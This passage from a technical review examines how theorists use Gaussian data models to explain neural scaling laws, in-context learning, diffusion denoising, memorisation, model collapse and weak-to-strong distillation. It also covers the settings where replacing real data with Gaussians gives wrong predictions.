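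Theorists rely on Gaussian universality when they apply these results to networks, because the networks' kernel features are not Gaussian on real data. Atanasov and colleagues name it as one of the three principles behind their calculations, but they say it is not obvious when it holds for kernels in general, and they cite low-dimensional examples in which the theory fails. Treating the matrix F as random is a separate assumption. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) acknowledge in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* that the relation between the features of a real finite-width network and those of the infinite-width network is generally unknown.

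### Dividing a compute budget

Training time is the third resource. Under gradient descent with fixed features, a mode with eigenvalue λ takes about 1/λ units of time to learn. After time t, the model has learned roughly the first t^(1/α) modes, and the error from the remaining modes falls as t^(−(β−1)/α). In the running example, the exponent is 0.27 for time and 0.4 for data and parameters.

Bordelon and colleagues used dynamical mean-field theory to solve the full problem, in which a random features model is trained on a finite dataset by gradient descent on squared loss. Their solution gives the exponent above when training time is the bottleneck. It also reproduces several behaviours of real networks. Early in training, the extra loss from finite width falls as 1/N for every task, and a task-dependent exponent appears only later. When training reuses the same data, a gap between training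 and test error builds up gradually. When the number of parameters is the bottleneck, they give the exponent min(β − 1, 2α), whereas Atanasov and colleagues' calculation has α in place of 2α. The two differ only when β is greater than α + 1.

The amount of computation C is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training steps. A large model trained briefly leaves many modes unlearned, and a small model trained for a long time cannot represent them. The best compromise in the simplest case is for the two thresholds to coincide, so that N = t^(1/α). Substituting this into C = Nt gives

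N ∝ C^(1/(1+α)), t ∝ C^(α/(1+α)), E ∝ C^(−(β−1)/(1+α)).

For α = 1.5 and β = 1.4, the best way to use 100 times as much compute is to train a model with 6.3 times as many parameters for 16 times as many steps, which roughly halves the error. Bordelon and colleagues conclude that training time should grow faster than model size, which they describe as consistent with recent measurements on large models.

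*4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studied the same kind of model with unlimited fresh data and stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small random batch at each step. It found two further contributions to the error. One is noise from the random batches. The other comes from the random matrix F, which spreads a small part of each leading feature over many directions that are slow to learn. Which contributions matter depends on α and β, which divides the possible problems into four main phases. The table gives the paper's formulas in the notation used here, for α = 1.5.

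| β | What limits training | Best model size | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | The model's capacity | C^0.40 | C^(−0.16) |
| 2.8 | Features distorted by F | C^0.46 | C^(−0.64) |
| 4.0 | Batch noise and distorted features | C^0.50 | C^(−0.67) |

In the first case, it is best to train each model close to its limit. In the other two, it is better to stop earlier and use the compute for a larger model. Over a large range of α and β, the best model size grows as the square root of compute. Paquette and colleagues identify this with Chinchilla scaling, the rule that Hoffmann and colleagues had found for language models.

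One group finds that the measurements support unequal growth of model size and training time, while the other finds support for equal growth. The Gaussian model allows both, depending on the spectrum and the target, so agreement with either rule is weak evidence for the model until someone measures α and β independently for the data in question.

Paquette and colleagues tested their predictions on simulations of the solvable model. At one setting, the fitted exponent for the loss was 0.648, against a theoretical value of 0.643. Two fits for the best model size gave exponents of 0.508 and 0.525, against a theoretical value of 0.5. They warn that the fitted exponents were still drifting towards their final values with a day of computation on one A100 graphics processor, and that the drift can last extremely long near a boundary between phases. An exponent measured on a real network may therefore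 describe only the range of sizes tested.

Bordelon and colleagues also trained real networks. The loss of a convolutional network on CIFAR-5M fitted the sum of a power law in training time and a power law in width. Wider transformers did better when trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, but could overfit when trained on only 5 million. The solvable model shows the same qualitative behaviour, but they obtained the CIFAR-5M exponents by fitting the measured losses.

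### When the features change

The networks of most practical interest learn their features, and Bordelon and colleagues observed that such networks can follow steeper power laws than the theory for fixed features allows. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) relates this to whether the target is easy, meaning that it has a finite norm in the space of functions associated with the network's initial kernel (β > α + 1 in the notation above). Feature learning can increase the exponents for training time and compute when the target is hard, but does not change them when it is easy. The running example, with β = 1.4 and α = 1.5, is hard.

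The same paper also tests deep nonlinear networks trained to fit nonlinear functions. In many cases, the spectrum of the initial kernel was enough to predict the test loss, even though the networks learned new features during training. The Gaussian description of a network before training can therefore still be useful, as long as the theory also accounts for how feature learning changes the training dynamics.

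Karkada and colleagues found that the training time for single polynomials is proportional to 1/√λ instead of 1/λ, which suggests how large the effect could be. If this scaling held for every mode of a complicated target, the number of modes learned by time t would grow as t^(2/α), and the exponent for time would double, from 0.27 to 0.53 in the running example.

Recent theories start from the observation that networks often learn features one at a time, with long plateaus and sudden drops in the loss. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) analyses a two-layer network learning a target that combines functions of several input directions in a hierarchy. It derives the plateaus, the order in which features appear and the overall scaling law from a single mechanism. It also notes that, with few exceptions, the mathematical theory of scaling laws is still limited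 to linear models and networks whose features barely change during training.

*Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives a power law from sudden learning in the limit of very wide networks with very small initial weights. If the k-th feature appears abruptly at time k^1.5 and removes k^(−1.4) from the loss, the remaining loss falls with time t as t^(−0.27), just as in the fixed-feature example. We therefore cannot tell from a smooth scaling law alone whether a network is fitting fixed features or discovering new ones. Step-like drops can add up to any decreasing curve, and the power law in this theory also comes from an assumed power law in the data.

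*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) uses heuristic arguments instead of exact learning curves to predict how many samples a feature-learning network needs when its weights follow a Bayesian posterior distribution. This approach relies on physicists' experience that a scaling exponent is often easier to predict than the exact value of the quantity that scales.

### Predicting exponents in advance

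A theory with adjustable α and β can match almost any measured exponent, so predicting the exponent before measuring the learning curve is a stricter test. Simon and colleagues call this the decisive test for theories of scaling laws, and judged in April 2026 that no framework yet passes it robustly across realistic settings. They add that the exponents may depend on the architecture and optimiser as well as the data.

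Gaussian models have had some success with fixed features. Wei and colleagues closely predicted the scaling exponents on CIFAR-100, but they needed estimates of the kernel's spectrum and its alignment with the labels, and their predictions were for kernel regression, not ordinary network training.

For networks trained in the ordinary way, the evidence about what determines the exponent is less direct. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* reports that merging the classes of an image dataset into broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, which suggests that the exponent mostly reflects the inputs. The Gaussian model is consistent with this result if the coefficients of the fine and coarse labels fall off at the same rate, but it does not explain why they should.

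*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts scaling laws for language without using a kernel or Gaussian data. It starts from two measured properties of a text. The first is the uncertainty about the next token given the m preceding tokens, which falls towards a floor as m grows, with the excess over the floor proportional to m^(−γ). The second is the strength of the correlation between tokens m positions apart, which falls as m^(−η).

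A training set of T tokens determines these correlations only up to a sampling error of about 1/√T. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that a model can make use of a distant token only if the correlation at that distance stands out from this error. The usable context then grows as T^(1/(2η)), and the part of the loss above the floor falls as

T^(−γ/(2η)).

The measured values for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, were γ = 0.325 and η = 0.88, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the values were 0.265 and 0.94, which give 0.141. Training on ten times as much text should therefore divide the reducible loss by about 1.5 for the stories and 1.4 for the articles.

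Transformers trained from scratch matched both predictions, within the estimated uncertainties, over most of the range tested. In a more detailed check, Cagnetta and colleagues plotted a learning curve for each context length and rescaled the axes using only γ and η. The curves nearly coincided, as predicted.

The prediction depends partly on trained networks. Nobody can estimate the uncertainty of the next token by counting long passages, because almost every long passage is unique. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore measured γ from the losses of their best trained models at different context lengths. Several architectures gave consistent values, which supports treating γ as a property of the text. This measurement still differs from the one they predicted, because it compares context lengths at a fixed amount of data.

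The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, so more data helps mainly by extending that reach. The measured curves support this for transformers. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, because the number of possible contexts grows too fast with length for fixed features to cover. They expect much smaller exponents for these models. If they are right, the Gaussian models in this section describe learners that would scale worse than transformers on the same text.

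The experiments covered usable contexts of a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. On the Wikipedia articles, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that, and the prediction uses only the first power law. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to commercial models, which are trained on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once.

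## Which claims about in-context learning, diffusion models and synthetic data rest on Gaussian models?

Theorists have used Gaussian data to study other behaviours of large models: how a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt, why image generators rarely copy their training images, what happens when models train on the output of other models, and whether a weak model can teach a stronger one. Most of these papers assume that the data are Gaussian. They don't prove that text or photographs would give the same results, so the evidence that their results apply to large models comes from comparisons with trained networks.

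### Learning a task from the prompt

A language model given a few translated sentences in its prompt can often translate the next one with no change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. Two practical questions are how many pretraining examples and how many different pretraining tasks a model needs before it can handle a new task. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) answer them for linear regression in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*.

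Each prompt in Lu and colleagues' model contains ℓ labelled examples and a final input without a label. Each input x is an isotropic Gaussian vector in d dimensions, and its label is x·w plus noise of variance σ². The vector w is the task, which is fixed within a prompt but varies between prompts. Before training, Lu and colleagues draw k tasks from a Gaussian distribution, and each of the n training prompts uses one of them.

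The learner is a single attention layer without the softmax step. After some simplification, its prediction for the final input x is

x·Γŵ, with ŵ = (d/ℓ) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

plus a term that depends on the average squared label. The vector ŵ is a rough estimate of the task, computed from the prompt alone. If Γ is the identity matrix, the layer predicts roughly x·w for any task, old or new. Pretraining amounts to ridge regression on the d² entries of Γ.

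In the limit of large d, the error depends on the noise, the ridge and three ratios: ℓ/d, k/d and n/d². Write a for k/d and b for n/d². If both exceed 1, the prompts are long and the ridge is negligible, the error on new tasks tends to

σ² · [1 + a/((a − 1)(b − 1))].

If d = 100, σ² = 0.01 and n = 20,000, then b = 2, and the error is 0.12 with 110 training tasks, 0.03 with 200 and 0.021 with 1,000. The divergence at b = 1 is the double-descent peak, where the number of prompts equals the number of entries in Γ.

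The number of tasks matters because k tasks span only k directions. If k is less than d, ŵ contains only estimation noise in the other directions during pretraining, so the layer learns to discard them. This helps on the training tasks, but part of any new task lies in the discarded directions. Lu and colleagues measure this effect as the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. Without label noise, and with long prompts and plenty of pretraining data, this gap tends to 1 − k/d when k is below d, and to zero when k is above d. With 50 tasks in 100 dimensions, the gap is half the signal variance.

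For comparison, they analysed the best predictor given the training tasks and the assumption that every prompt uses one of them. This predictor, which only memorises, would need a number of training tasks exponential in d to do well on new ones.

If a layer is trained on too few tasks without a ridge penalty, its error on new tasks grows without limit as the prompt gets longer. The noise in ŵ acts as a penalty on the weights for directions missing from the training tasks, and long prompts remove that noise.

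Lu and colleagues also trained full transformers on the same regression problems, with dimension d set to 20, 40 and 80. According to the theory, the double-descent peak should occur at a number of prompts proportional to d². The fitted exponents were 1.87 for a fully parameterised layer without softmax, 1.66 for softmax attention alone, and 2.13 and 2.08 for networks with two and three blocks of attention and ordinary layers. In the two-block network, the gap in performance between new and training tasks also closed as the number of tasks grew, though at fewer than d tasks. Raventós and colleagues had already observed such a transition in transformers in 2023, and the theory was partly meant to explain it.

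These checks test the simplified architecture but not the Gaussian assumption, because the transformers received the same Gaussian inputs that the theory assumes. Parts of the derivation are heuristic. Lu and colleagues invoke universality to check one limiting case and suggest it could extend the theory to attention with nonlinear features. They don't expect the double-descent peak to appear in language models, which are trained on most of their text only once.

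### Denoising at high noise

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. The network is trained to recover original images from copies with added Gaussian noise. To generate a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, lowering the noise level to nearly zero.

For Gaussian data, the best denoiser has an explicit formula. Let the data have mean μ and variance λᵢ along the covariance eigenvector uᵢ, and let σ now denote the standard deviation of the added noise. Then

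D(x) = μ + Σ [λᵢ/(λᵢ + σ²)] (uᵢ·(x − μ)) uᵢ.

The factor in square brackets has the same form as the learnability in ridge regression, with σ² in place of κ. Components along directions with variance far above σ² pass through almost unchanged, and the others shrink toward the mean. As σ falls, more of them pass through, in order of variance, largest first. In photographs, layout and broad areas of colour have the largest variances, which fits the observation that generators produce the outline of a picture before its details.

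Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, used the measured mean and covariance of each dataset to compare this formula with three published networks, trained on CIFAR-10, human faces (FFHQ) and animal faces (AFHQv2). At noise levels above 1.08, on a scale where sampling starts at 80, the formula accounted for more than 99 per cent of the networks' *score*, (D(x) − x)/σ², measured by squared length. This is an easy test at the highest noise levels, because most of the score points towards the mean whatever the covariance.

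Following a whole sampling run from the same starting noise is a harder test. The Gaussian prediction stayed close to the CIFAR-10 network for about nine steps, until σ had fallen to about 1.9, and to the two face networks for about 17 steps, until σ had fallen to about 4.4. This agreement is stronger than performance universality because the formula and the network give similar outputs for the same input.

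Part of the agreement can be explained without a central limit theorem. For a finite set of images, the best denoiser outputs a weighted average of those images, with more weight on the ones closest to the noisy input. When the noise level σ is much larger than the spread of the whole dataset, the weights are nearly equal and vary almost linearly with the input, so the average depends only on the mean and covariance. This argument applies to any bounded dataset. On real images, the formula also worked at noise levels well below those the argument covers. Wang and Vastola suggest this may be because the data are smooth and close to low-dimensional.

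At low noise, where edges and textures form, the Gaussian formula no longer describes the networks well. The exact best denoiser for the training images is an even worse match there. That denoiser can only reproduce training images, so the mismatch suggests that the networks generalise. A mixture of Gaussians fitted to clusters of images matched the networks better, although at low noise the match for CIFAR-10 got worse again beyond about 100 clusters.

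The formula also saves computation. Wang and Vastola replaced the first part of each sampling run with the Gaussian solution and used the network only for the rest. They judged the results by FID, a standard measure (lower is better) that compares the means and covariances of a recognition network's features on generated and real images.

| Dataset | Network calls, standard | FID | Network calls, with Gaussian start | FID |
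|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35 | 1.958 | 25 | 1.934 |
| Animal faces | 79 | 2.043 | 59 | 2.026 |
| Human faces | 79 | 2.464 | 67 | 2.561 |

### Why copying comes late

A denoiser with the lowest possible training loss could only reproduce its training images. Large networks have enough parameters to approach that loss. Some public image generators copy some of their training data, but most of their output is new. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, explain the new output by the length of training. They find that networks produce good images long before they start to memorise, and that the gap between the two grows with the size of the dataset.

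Their solvable model has isotropic Gaussian data in d dimensions and a random features denoiser with p neurons. Under gradient descent, each direction in the space of weights takes a time proportional to p/d divided by an eigenvalue of the features' covariance on the noisy training data. When p is much larger than n, and n much larger than d, the eigenvalues that matter form two groups:

- About d eigenvalues are proportional to p/d and do not depend on n, so the model learns these directions in a fixed time.
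- About n eigenvalues are close to v²p/n, where v² depends on the activation and the noise level. The time for these directions is about n/(dv²), which grows in proportion to the number of samples.

The random features equivalence suggests that the first group comes from the linear part of the neurons' response and the second from the nonlinear remainder. The linear part is sufficient for the model because the best denoiser for Gaussian data is linear. The nonlinear remainder allows the model to fit individual samples.

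Bonnaire and colleagues looked for the same two timescales in U-Nets, a standard architecture for denoising, trained on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. In a network with 4 million parameters, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the size of the dataset. Copies appeared after about 300 steps per training image, which is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. This delay was still proportional to the size of the dataset when every step used all the images, so it does not arise merely because the network sees each image less often in a larger dataset.

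The solvable model did not predict the effect of network size. In the model, neither time depends on p once p is large, but doubling the width of the U-Net roughly halved both times. The difference may come from how each set-up scales its weights and learning rate.

Bonnaire and colleagues assume Gaussian data and derive their formula for the spectrum with the heuristic replica method. An earlier derivation by George, Veiga and Macris relied on Gaussian equivalence for the features. In the solvable model, the best denoiser is linear, so everything learned after the first phase is memorisation. A U-Net, by contrast, must learn a great deal of nonlinear structure before it can generate a face, and the solvable model does not explain why it learns that structure before it memorises training images.

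### Training on the output of other models

As model-generated text and images spread across the web, later models train on them. *Model collapse* is the loss of quality that can result. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, study it as repeated linear regression. The first generation fits a least-squares predictor to m samples with true labels. The next fits m fresh inputs with labels from the first predictor, and so on, always with label noise of variance σ₀². After G generations, a final learner fits n samples with labels from the last predictor and noise of variance σ². All inputs come from the same Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. If m and n both exceed d, the final squared error relative to the truth is approximately

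σ²·d/(n − d) + G·σ₀²·d/(m − d).

Each generation adds its own estimation error, which the next generation learns as if it were part of the truth. These errors are independent, so their variances add up, as in a random walk. In one of the paper's settings (d = 300, m = 600, n = 1,000, σ₀² = 0.04 and σ² = 0.01), the formula gives an error of 0.004 with true labels, 0.044 after one generation and 0.40 after ten. A larger n reduces only the first term, which is the 0.004 error with true labels.

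This formula depends little on the Gaussian assumption, because each added term is the variance of an ordinary least-squares fit, and the theorem of Hastie and colleagues also covers many non-Gaussian inputs.

If each generation has fewer samples (m) than dimensions (d), the labels lose signal even without noise. A fit to m samples keeps only the part of the target that lies in the space those samples span, which on average has a fraction m/d of the target's squared length. If every generation uses new inputs, the average fraction left after G generations is (m/d)^G. When m is half of d, about 3 per cent is left after five generations. If all generations reuse the same inputs, the loss occurs only once.

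Dohmatob and colleagues also derive a modified scaling law for power-law spectra. Let m be the size of the generator's dataset and n the number of model-labelled examples the learner receives. With noiseless final labels and a fixed number of generations, once n exceeds m, the best achievable error falls as m grows. The ridge penalty that would be best for clean data can even make the error rise as n grows. The paper trains no neural networks, but in a test with kernel regression on up to 1,000 MNIST images, the error stopped falling as the learner received more model-labelled data.

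The error grows steadily with G only if every generation discards all earlier data. If the g-th generation uses g times as many samples as the first, the error grows only like the logarithm of G. *Position* (2025) uses the same regression problem to show how competing definitions of model collapse make published results seem to conflict. When each generation's data replace the last, the error diverges, which counts as collapse under one definition but not under another that requires the variance to vanish. When new data accumulate alongside the old, an earlier study correctly found no collapse by its own definition, but a different definition would count this as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers many models that train on one another's output. In its linear regression setting, whether a model collapses depends only on its position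 in the network of exchanges, provided that the models perform comparably on real data.

Model-generated data usually mix with real data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, analyse a training set in which a fraction q of the labels follow a wrong linear rule. Let c² be the average squared difference between the wrong and the true label. With isotropic Gaussian inputs and many more samples than dimensions, the error is approximately

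σ²·d/n + q²c².

A learner that treats all samples alike converges to a blend of the two rules, which differs from the true rule by a fraction q of the difference between them. If c is the size of that difference, the squared error is q²c², and more data in the same proportions does not reduce it. Giving the synthetic samples less weight does not eliminate the error unless their weight goes to zero.

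According to the abstract, even 1 per cent of synthetic data can lead to collapse. The formula supports this only in the weak sense that more data stop helping, which is much milder than a model producing gibberish. If σ² and c² are both 1, the error floor with 1 per cent synthetic data is 0.0001, and the learner needs 10,000 samples per dimension before its ordinary error is that small. With 10 per cent synthetic data, the floor is 0.01, and the ordinary error falls to that level at 100 samples per dimension.

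Dohmatob and colleagues tested the trend on networks that the theory does not cover. In two-layer networks trained on MNIST with partly synthetic labels, the error fell more slowly and then levelled off, and this effect disappeared only as the synthetic share approached zero. Moderate amounts of model-written children's stories in the training data slowed the improvement of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. The researchers expect a plateau there too, but did not observe one.

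A random-features version of the theory predicts that larger models suffer more from poor synthetic data while they have fewer features than samples, and may suffer less once they have more features than samples. GPT-2 models with 12, 18 and 24 layers, trained only on synthetic stories, showed a reversal in this direction. The larger models had lower test loss below 10 billion tokens, and the smaller ones had lower test loss above 30 billion. The theory does not predict where in that range the crossover falls.

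### When a weak teacher helps

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform its teacher. Burns and colleagues (2023) studied this effect, called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. In *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) ask whether a teacher's labels can be better for the student than true labels.

The student is a linear model with more Gaussian features than samples, fitted without a ridge penalty. As in the ridge learning curve, it recovers on average a fraction Lᵢ of the teacher's coefficient along eigenvector i, and the part it doesn't learn acts as noise. The best teacher's coefficients are larger in magnitude than the true ones where Lᵢ is above Ω = (1/n) Σ Lⱼ², so that they come out about right after the student shrinks them. They are smaller where Lᵢ is below Ω, so that they add less noise. Ω also measures overfitting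 in the ridge curve.

When the eigenvalues fall as i^(−2) and there are many more features than samples, Ω is about one half. The best teacher then multiplies the true coefficient by about 1.2 where Lᵢ is 0.7, and by about 0.5 where Lᵢ is 0.3. If the teacher can only keep or drop each feature, it should drop those with Lᵢ below about 0.29. This second teacher is weaker than the student in that it uses fewer features, yet the student does better with its labels than with true ones.

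The advantage is limited. Ildiz and colleagues prove that, for power-law spectra, even the best teacher does not change the scaling exponent. In the example above, without label noise, the best teacher reduces the error from any one direction by at most a factor of two.

In Ildiz and colleagues' model, the student fits every label exactly, including the noise, and can still beat a student trained on true labels. Other theories instead hold that a strong student succeeds by not fitting its teacher's mistakes. But designing the best teacher requires knowing the true coefficients and the student's sample size, so the result shows how good a teacher's labels could be, and an actual weak model may not provide such labels. Ildiz and colleagues also derive the student's error when the teacher has itself learned from a limited dataset. Their proofs assume Gaussian features and do not cover the neural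 networks in their experiments.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies the same question in random feature networks. It cites a 2026 paper, "Improved scaling laws via weak-to-strong generalization in random feature ridge regression". A student that improved on its teacher's exponent would be compatible with the result of Ildiz and colleagues, because they compare the student with one trained on true labels.

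### Assumed and measured covariances

These calculations all replace a large model with a covariance matrix and a few ratios, such as tasks per dimension or samples per parameter. Where the researchers compared the calculations with networks, they predicted the direction of an effect better than its size. The transformers solved new tasks with less task diversity than the theory requires, and the random features model does not predict the figure of 300 steps per image.

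Wang and Vastola's formula is the exception, and the only one that uses the covariance of the actual training images. It was accurate enough to replace 15 to 30 per cent of the calls to the network. The models of in-context learning and memorisation use isotropic inputs, and those of synthetic data and weak teachers mostly use isotropic inputs or an assumed power law, so there was little reason to expect their constants to match those of a network trained on faces or stories.

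Agreement only on the direction of an effect is also weaker evidence for a particular mechanism. Networks generally learn smooth functions before irregular ones, which could delay a diffusion model's copying of its training images whether or not its features behave like Gaussian variables. The proportionality between the delay and the number of images is better support for the random features account because it is more specific.

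## When does replacing the data by Gaussians give the wrong answer?

The failures are easiest to study in models with fixed features, where the replacement is the only approximation. One of the clearest occurs in a random features model whose inputs are exactly Gaussian and isotropic in d dimensions. Hu and Lu proved that the replacement works for such a model in the proportional limit, where the numbers of samples and neurons grow linearly with d. Wen and colleagues showed that it fails when these numbers grow as d², because the model can then learn quadratic functions of the input, which are not Gaussian.

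### One direction or many

Wen and colleagues compare two targets. One is the single-index function

y = 1 + 2H₂(u·x) + H₃(u·x),

where u is a fixed direction of length 1, and H₂(t) = (t² − 1)/√2 and H₃ are the quadratic and cubic Hermite polynomials. The other target has random combinations of all the quadratic and all the cubic Hermite polynomials in the d coordinates in place of H₂(u·x) and H₃(u·x). The quadratic part has the same variance in both targets, and so does the cubic part, so the Gaussian surrogate predicts the same errors for both.

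The test used ReLU neurons, with d = 50 and n = 1,250 samples (n/d² = 0.5). Wen and colleagues trained with squared loss or hinge loss, and measured the squared error or the misclassification rate on fresh inputs.

| Training loss | Test loss | Single-index target | Random polynomial target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Squared | Surrogate correct | Surrogate correct |
| Squared | Misclassification | Surrogate wrong | Surrogate correct |
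| Hinge | Squared | Surrogate wrong | Surrogate correct |
| Hinge | Misclassification | Surrogate wrong | Surrogate correct |

A simpler model explains the pattern. Take all d(d + 1)/2 quadratic Hermite polynomials as the features, and fit a purely quadratic target by ridge regression. On a fresh input, the score is then approximately

α · (signal) + τz,

where α is the fraction of the signal that the fit recovers and z is an independent standard Gaussian variable. The term τz comes from estimation errors, which are spread over so many features that the central limit theorem applies to their sum. The signal of a random polynomial is also a sum of many small terms, so its score is nearly Gaussian. But the signal of the single-index target is (G² − 1)/√2, where G = u·x is one standard Gaussian variable, and adding dimensions does not change its shape.

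This signal has mean 0 and variance 1, like the Gaussian variable that replaces it. However, it is positive only when G is above 1 or below −1, which has probability 0.317, while the Gaussian variable is positive half the time. The signal's average fourth power is 15, compared with 3 for the Gaussian variable. For a quadratic target spread evenly over d directions, the average fourth power is 3 + 12/d, or 3.24 when d is 50.

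Suppose the true class is the sign of the signal, and the score equals the signal plus a standard Gaussian error. The average squared difference between score and signal is then 1, whatever the shape of the signal. But a classifier that uses the sign of the score misclassifies 25.0 per cent of inputs if the signal is standard Gaussian, and 28.7 per cent if it is (G² − 1)/√2, where G is standard Gaussian. The second signal is never below −0.71, so all its negative values lie close to the threshold, where a small error can change the predicted class.

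With hinge loss, the shape of the signal also affects training. The weights fitted to the data then differ from those fitted to the Gaussian surrogate, so even the squared test error is different.

In the proportional limit, this problem doesn't arise for a single-index target, because the model learns only the linear part of the target, and u·x is Gaussian if the inputs are. Wen and colleagues find that single-index and multi-index targets always need a correction at the quadratic scale unless both losses are quadratic. More complicated targets, such as u·x multiplied by a polynomial in many directions, can need one too.

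The surrogate also depends on which quantity one treats as the signal. If the label is a function of H₂(u·x), one can match the covariance of the features with either H₂(u·x) or u·x. In the proportional limit, only the second choice works. Wen and colleagues avoid such artificial failures by writing the label as a function of several signals, each a polynomial of a single degree and each approximately Gaussian on its own. The surrogate still fails at the quadratic scale with these signals.

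### Keeping a few coordinates as they are

Wen and colleagues repair the surrogate by leaving the direction u alone and replacing only the rest of the features. They call the result the *conditional Gaussian equivalent*. For a single-index target, the output of neuron j becomes

μ₀ + μ₁(wⱼ·u)G + μ₂(wⱼ·u)²H₂(G) + Gaussian remainder,

where wⱼ is the neuron's weight vector and μ₀, μ₁ and μ₂ are the constant, linear and quadratic Hermite coefficients of the activation function. The remainder is independent of G, and its covariance accounts for the rest of the layer.

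A target that depends on s directions requires s(s + 1)/2 non-Gaussian components. Three directions require 6, whereas there are 1,275 quadratic functions in 50 dimensions. Because the non-Gaussian part is so small, the convex Gaussian min-max theorem still applies to the rest, and the errors follow from scalar unknowns whose number grows only as s².

Wen and colleagues prove that this model has the same limiting training error as the random features model, and the same test error under further conditions. Like Hu and Lu, they swap samples one at a time, but in two rounds, replacing first the terms of degree three and above and then the quadratic terms. The theorems require Gaussian inputs, a polynomial activation function with a small linear coefficient, a smooth convex loss, and a ridge penalty that does not shrink too quickly. The theorems therefore do not cover the ReLU neurons and hinge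 loss of the four-way test, where the evidence is numerical.

The correction changes predictions about when a model can fit its training data. With 1,125 samples in 50 dimensions, a random features classifier could fit random labels once it had half as many neurons as samples, which is the classical perceptron capacity of two patterns per weight. When a single-index target generates the labels, the number of neurons needed depends on how strongly the labels follow the target. In simulations, the conditional model predicted this number closely, but the ordinary surrogate did not.

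Wen and colleagues also use the conditional model to describe decision boundaries. If the class is the sign of H₂(u·x), the true boundary consists of two hyperplanes, u·x = 1 and u·x = −1. With 2,250 samples in 30 dimensions, the conditional model accurately predicted how the probability of a positive classification varied between and beyond these hyperplanes.

### How squared loss can hide the failure

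Yaakoubi and colleagues give a formula that covers a wider range of non-Gaussian data. In this formula, the score on a fresh input x behaves like x·μ + αz, where μ is the average of the fitted weights and z is Gaussian. Any non-Gaussian shape in the score therefore comes from x·μ, the projection of the input onto μ. Yaakoubi and colleagues use the same framework to show why this shape affects some losses and not others.

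Their equations describe how each training sample shifts the fit. As in Hu and Lu's proof, including a sample moves its score from the leave-one-out value s₀ to a new value s, and γ measures how easily the fit adjusts. The averages of (s₀ − s) times the input and of (s₀ − s)² determine μ and α.

For the loss ½(y − s)², the shift is γ(s₀ − y)/(1 + γ), which is linear in s₀. If the label is a linear function of the input plus noise, both averages involve only products of two inputs, so the mean and covariance determine them. For the absolute-value loss |y − s|, the shift is s₀ − y, capped at size γ. The averages now depend on how often |s₀ − y| exceeds γ, so they depend on the shape of the distribution.

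This explains why the surrogate failed in the earlier test with two-peaked inputs once the loss included an absolute-value term. The formula with the correct shape predicted the error across the whole range of mixed losses, even though the absolute-value loss is not smooth enough to meet the paper's assumptions.

Yaakoubi and colleagues also tested real images. They merged the MNIST digits 3 and 6 into one class and 4 and 7 into the other, and trained a linear classifier on the raw pixels. The classifier's scores were clearly non-Gaussian, and their distribution closely followed the formula. Predictions that assumed Gaussian scores were far from the measured performance. A classifier trained and tested on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance also performed quite differently from the one trained on digits. Merging two digits gives each class two clusters, which probably makes non-Gaussian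 scores more likely than in an ordinary two-digit task.

Loureiro and colleagues had found the Gaussian model accurate for ridge regression on the same dataset, but they were predicting squared error. Both results fit the formula, which allows the Gaussian model to match the squared error on real data even when it doesn't match the scores.

The derivation has two unproved steps: it treats the fitted weights as Gaussian, and it extends the convex Gaussian min-max theorem to non-Gaussian data. Zhang and colleagues' later proof of a similar formula supports the derivation, as does its agreement with the known error of ridge regression and with the equations Mai and Liao derived independently for classification.

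The formula also implies that if each input is the sum of a structured part and independent Gaussian noise, only the structured part can make the score non-Gaussian. In a dataset made of clusters, the structured part is the position of the cluster centre.

### Clusters that line up with the target

Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian Data All You Need?*, asked when a single Gaussian can replace a mixture of several. The labels in their model come from a teacher direction ξ and do not depend directly on the cluster. A single Gaussian gives the same errors as the mixture if the clusters share a covariance matrix, the loss and the teacher treat positive and negative values symmetrically, and ξ is uncorrelated with the cluster centres.

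Alignment between ξ and the centres changes this. For two equally likely clusters centred at c and −c, each with identity covariance, Pesce and colleagues derive an exact formula for ridge regression. The test error is the error for a single isotropic Gaussian multiplied by

1 − A(c·ξ)²,

where A depends on the noise, the penalty, the number of samples and the length of c. With the penalty and the 1.2 samples per dimension used in their simulations, and if there is no label noise and both c and ξ have length 1, A is 1/9. The error is then 11 per cent lower than the single-Gaussian prediction when the target points directly at a cluster centre.

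This discrepancy comes from the covariance, not from the two-peaked shape of the data. The isotropic Gaussian has only the covariance within each cluster, whereas the covariance of the whole mixture also includes a term ccᵀ from the spacing of the centres. Inserting this full covariance into the ridge learning curve derived earlier gives exactly Pesce and colleagues' correction. A single Gaussian with the full covariance therefore still predicts the ridge error.

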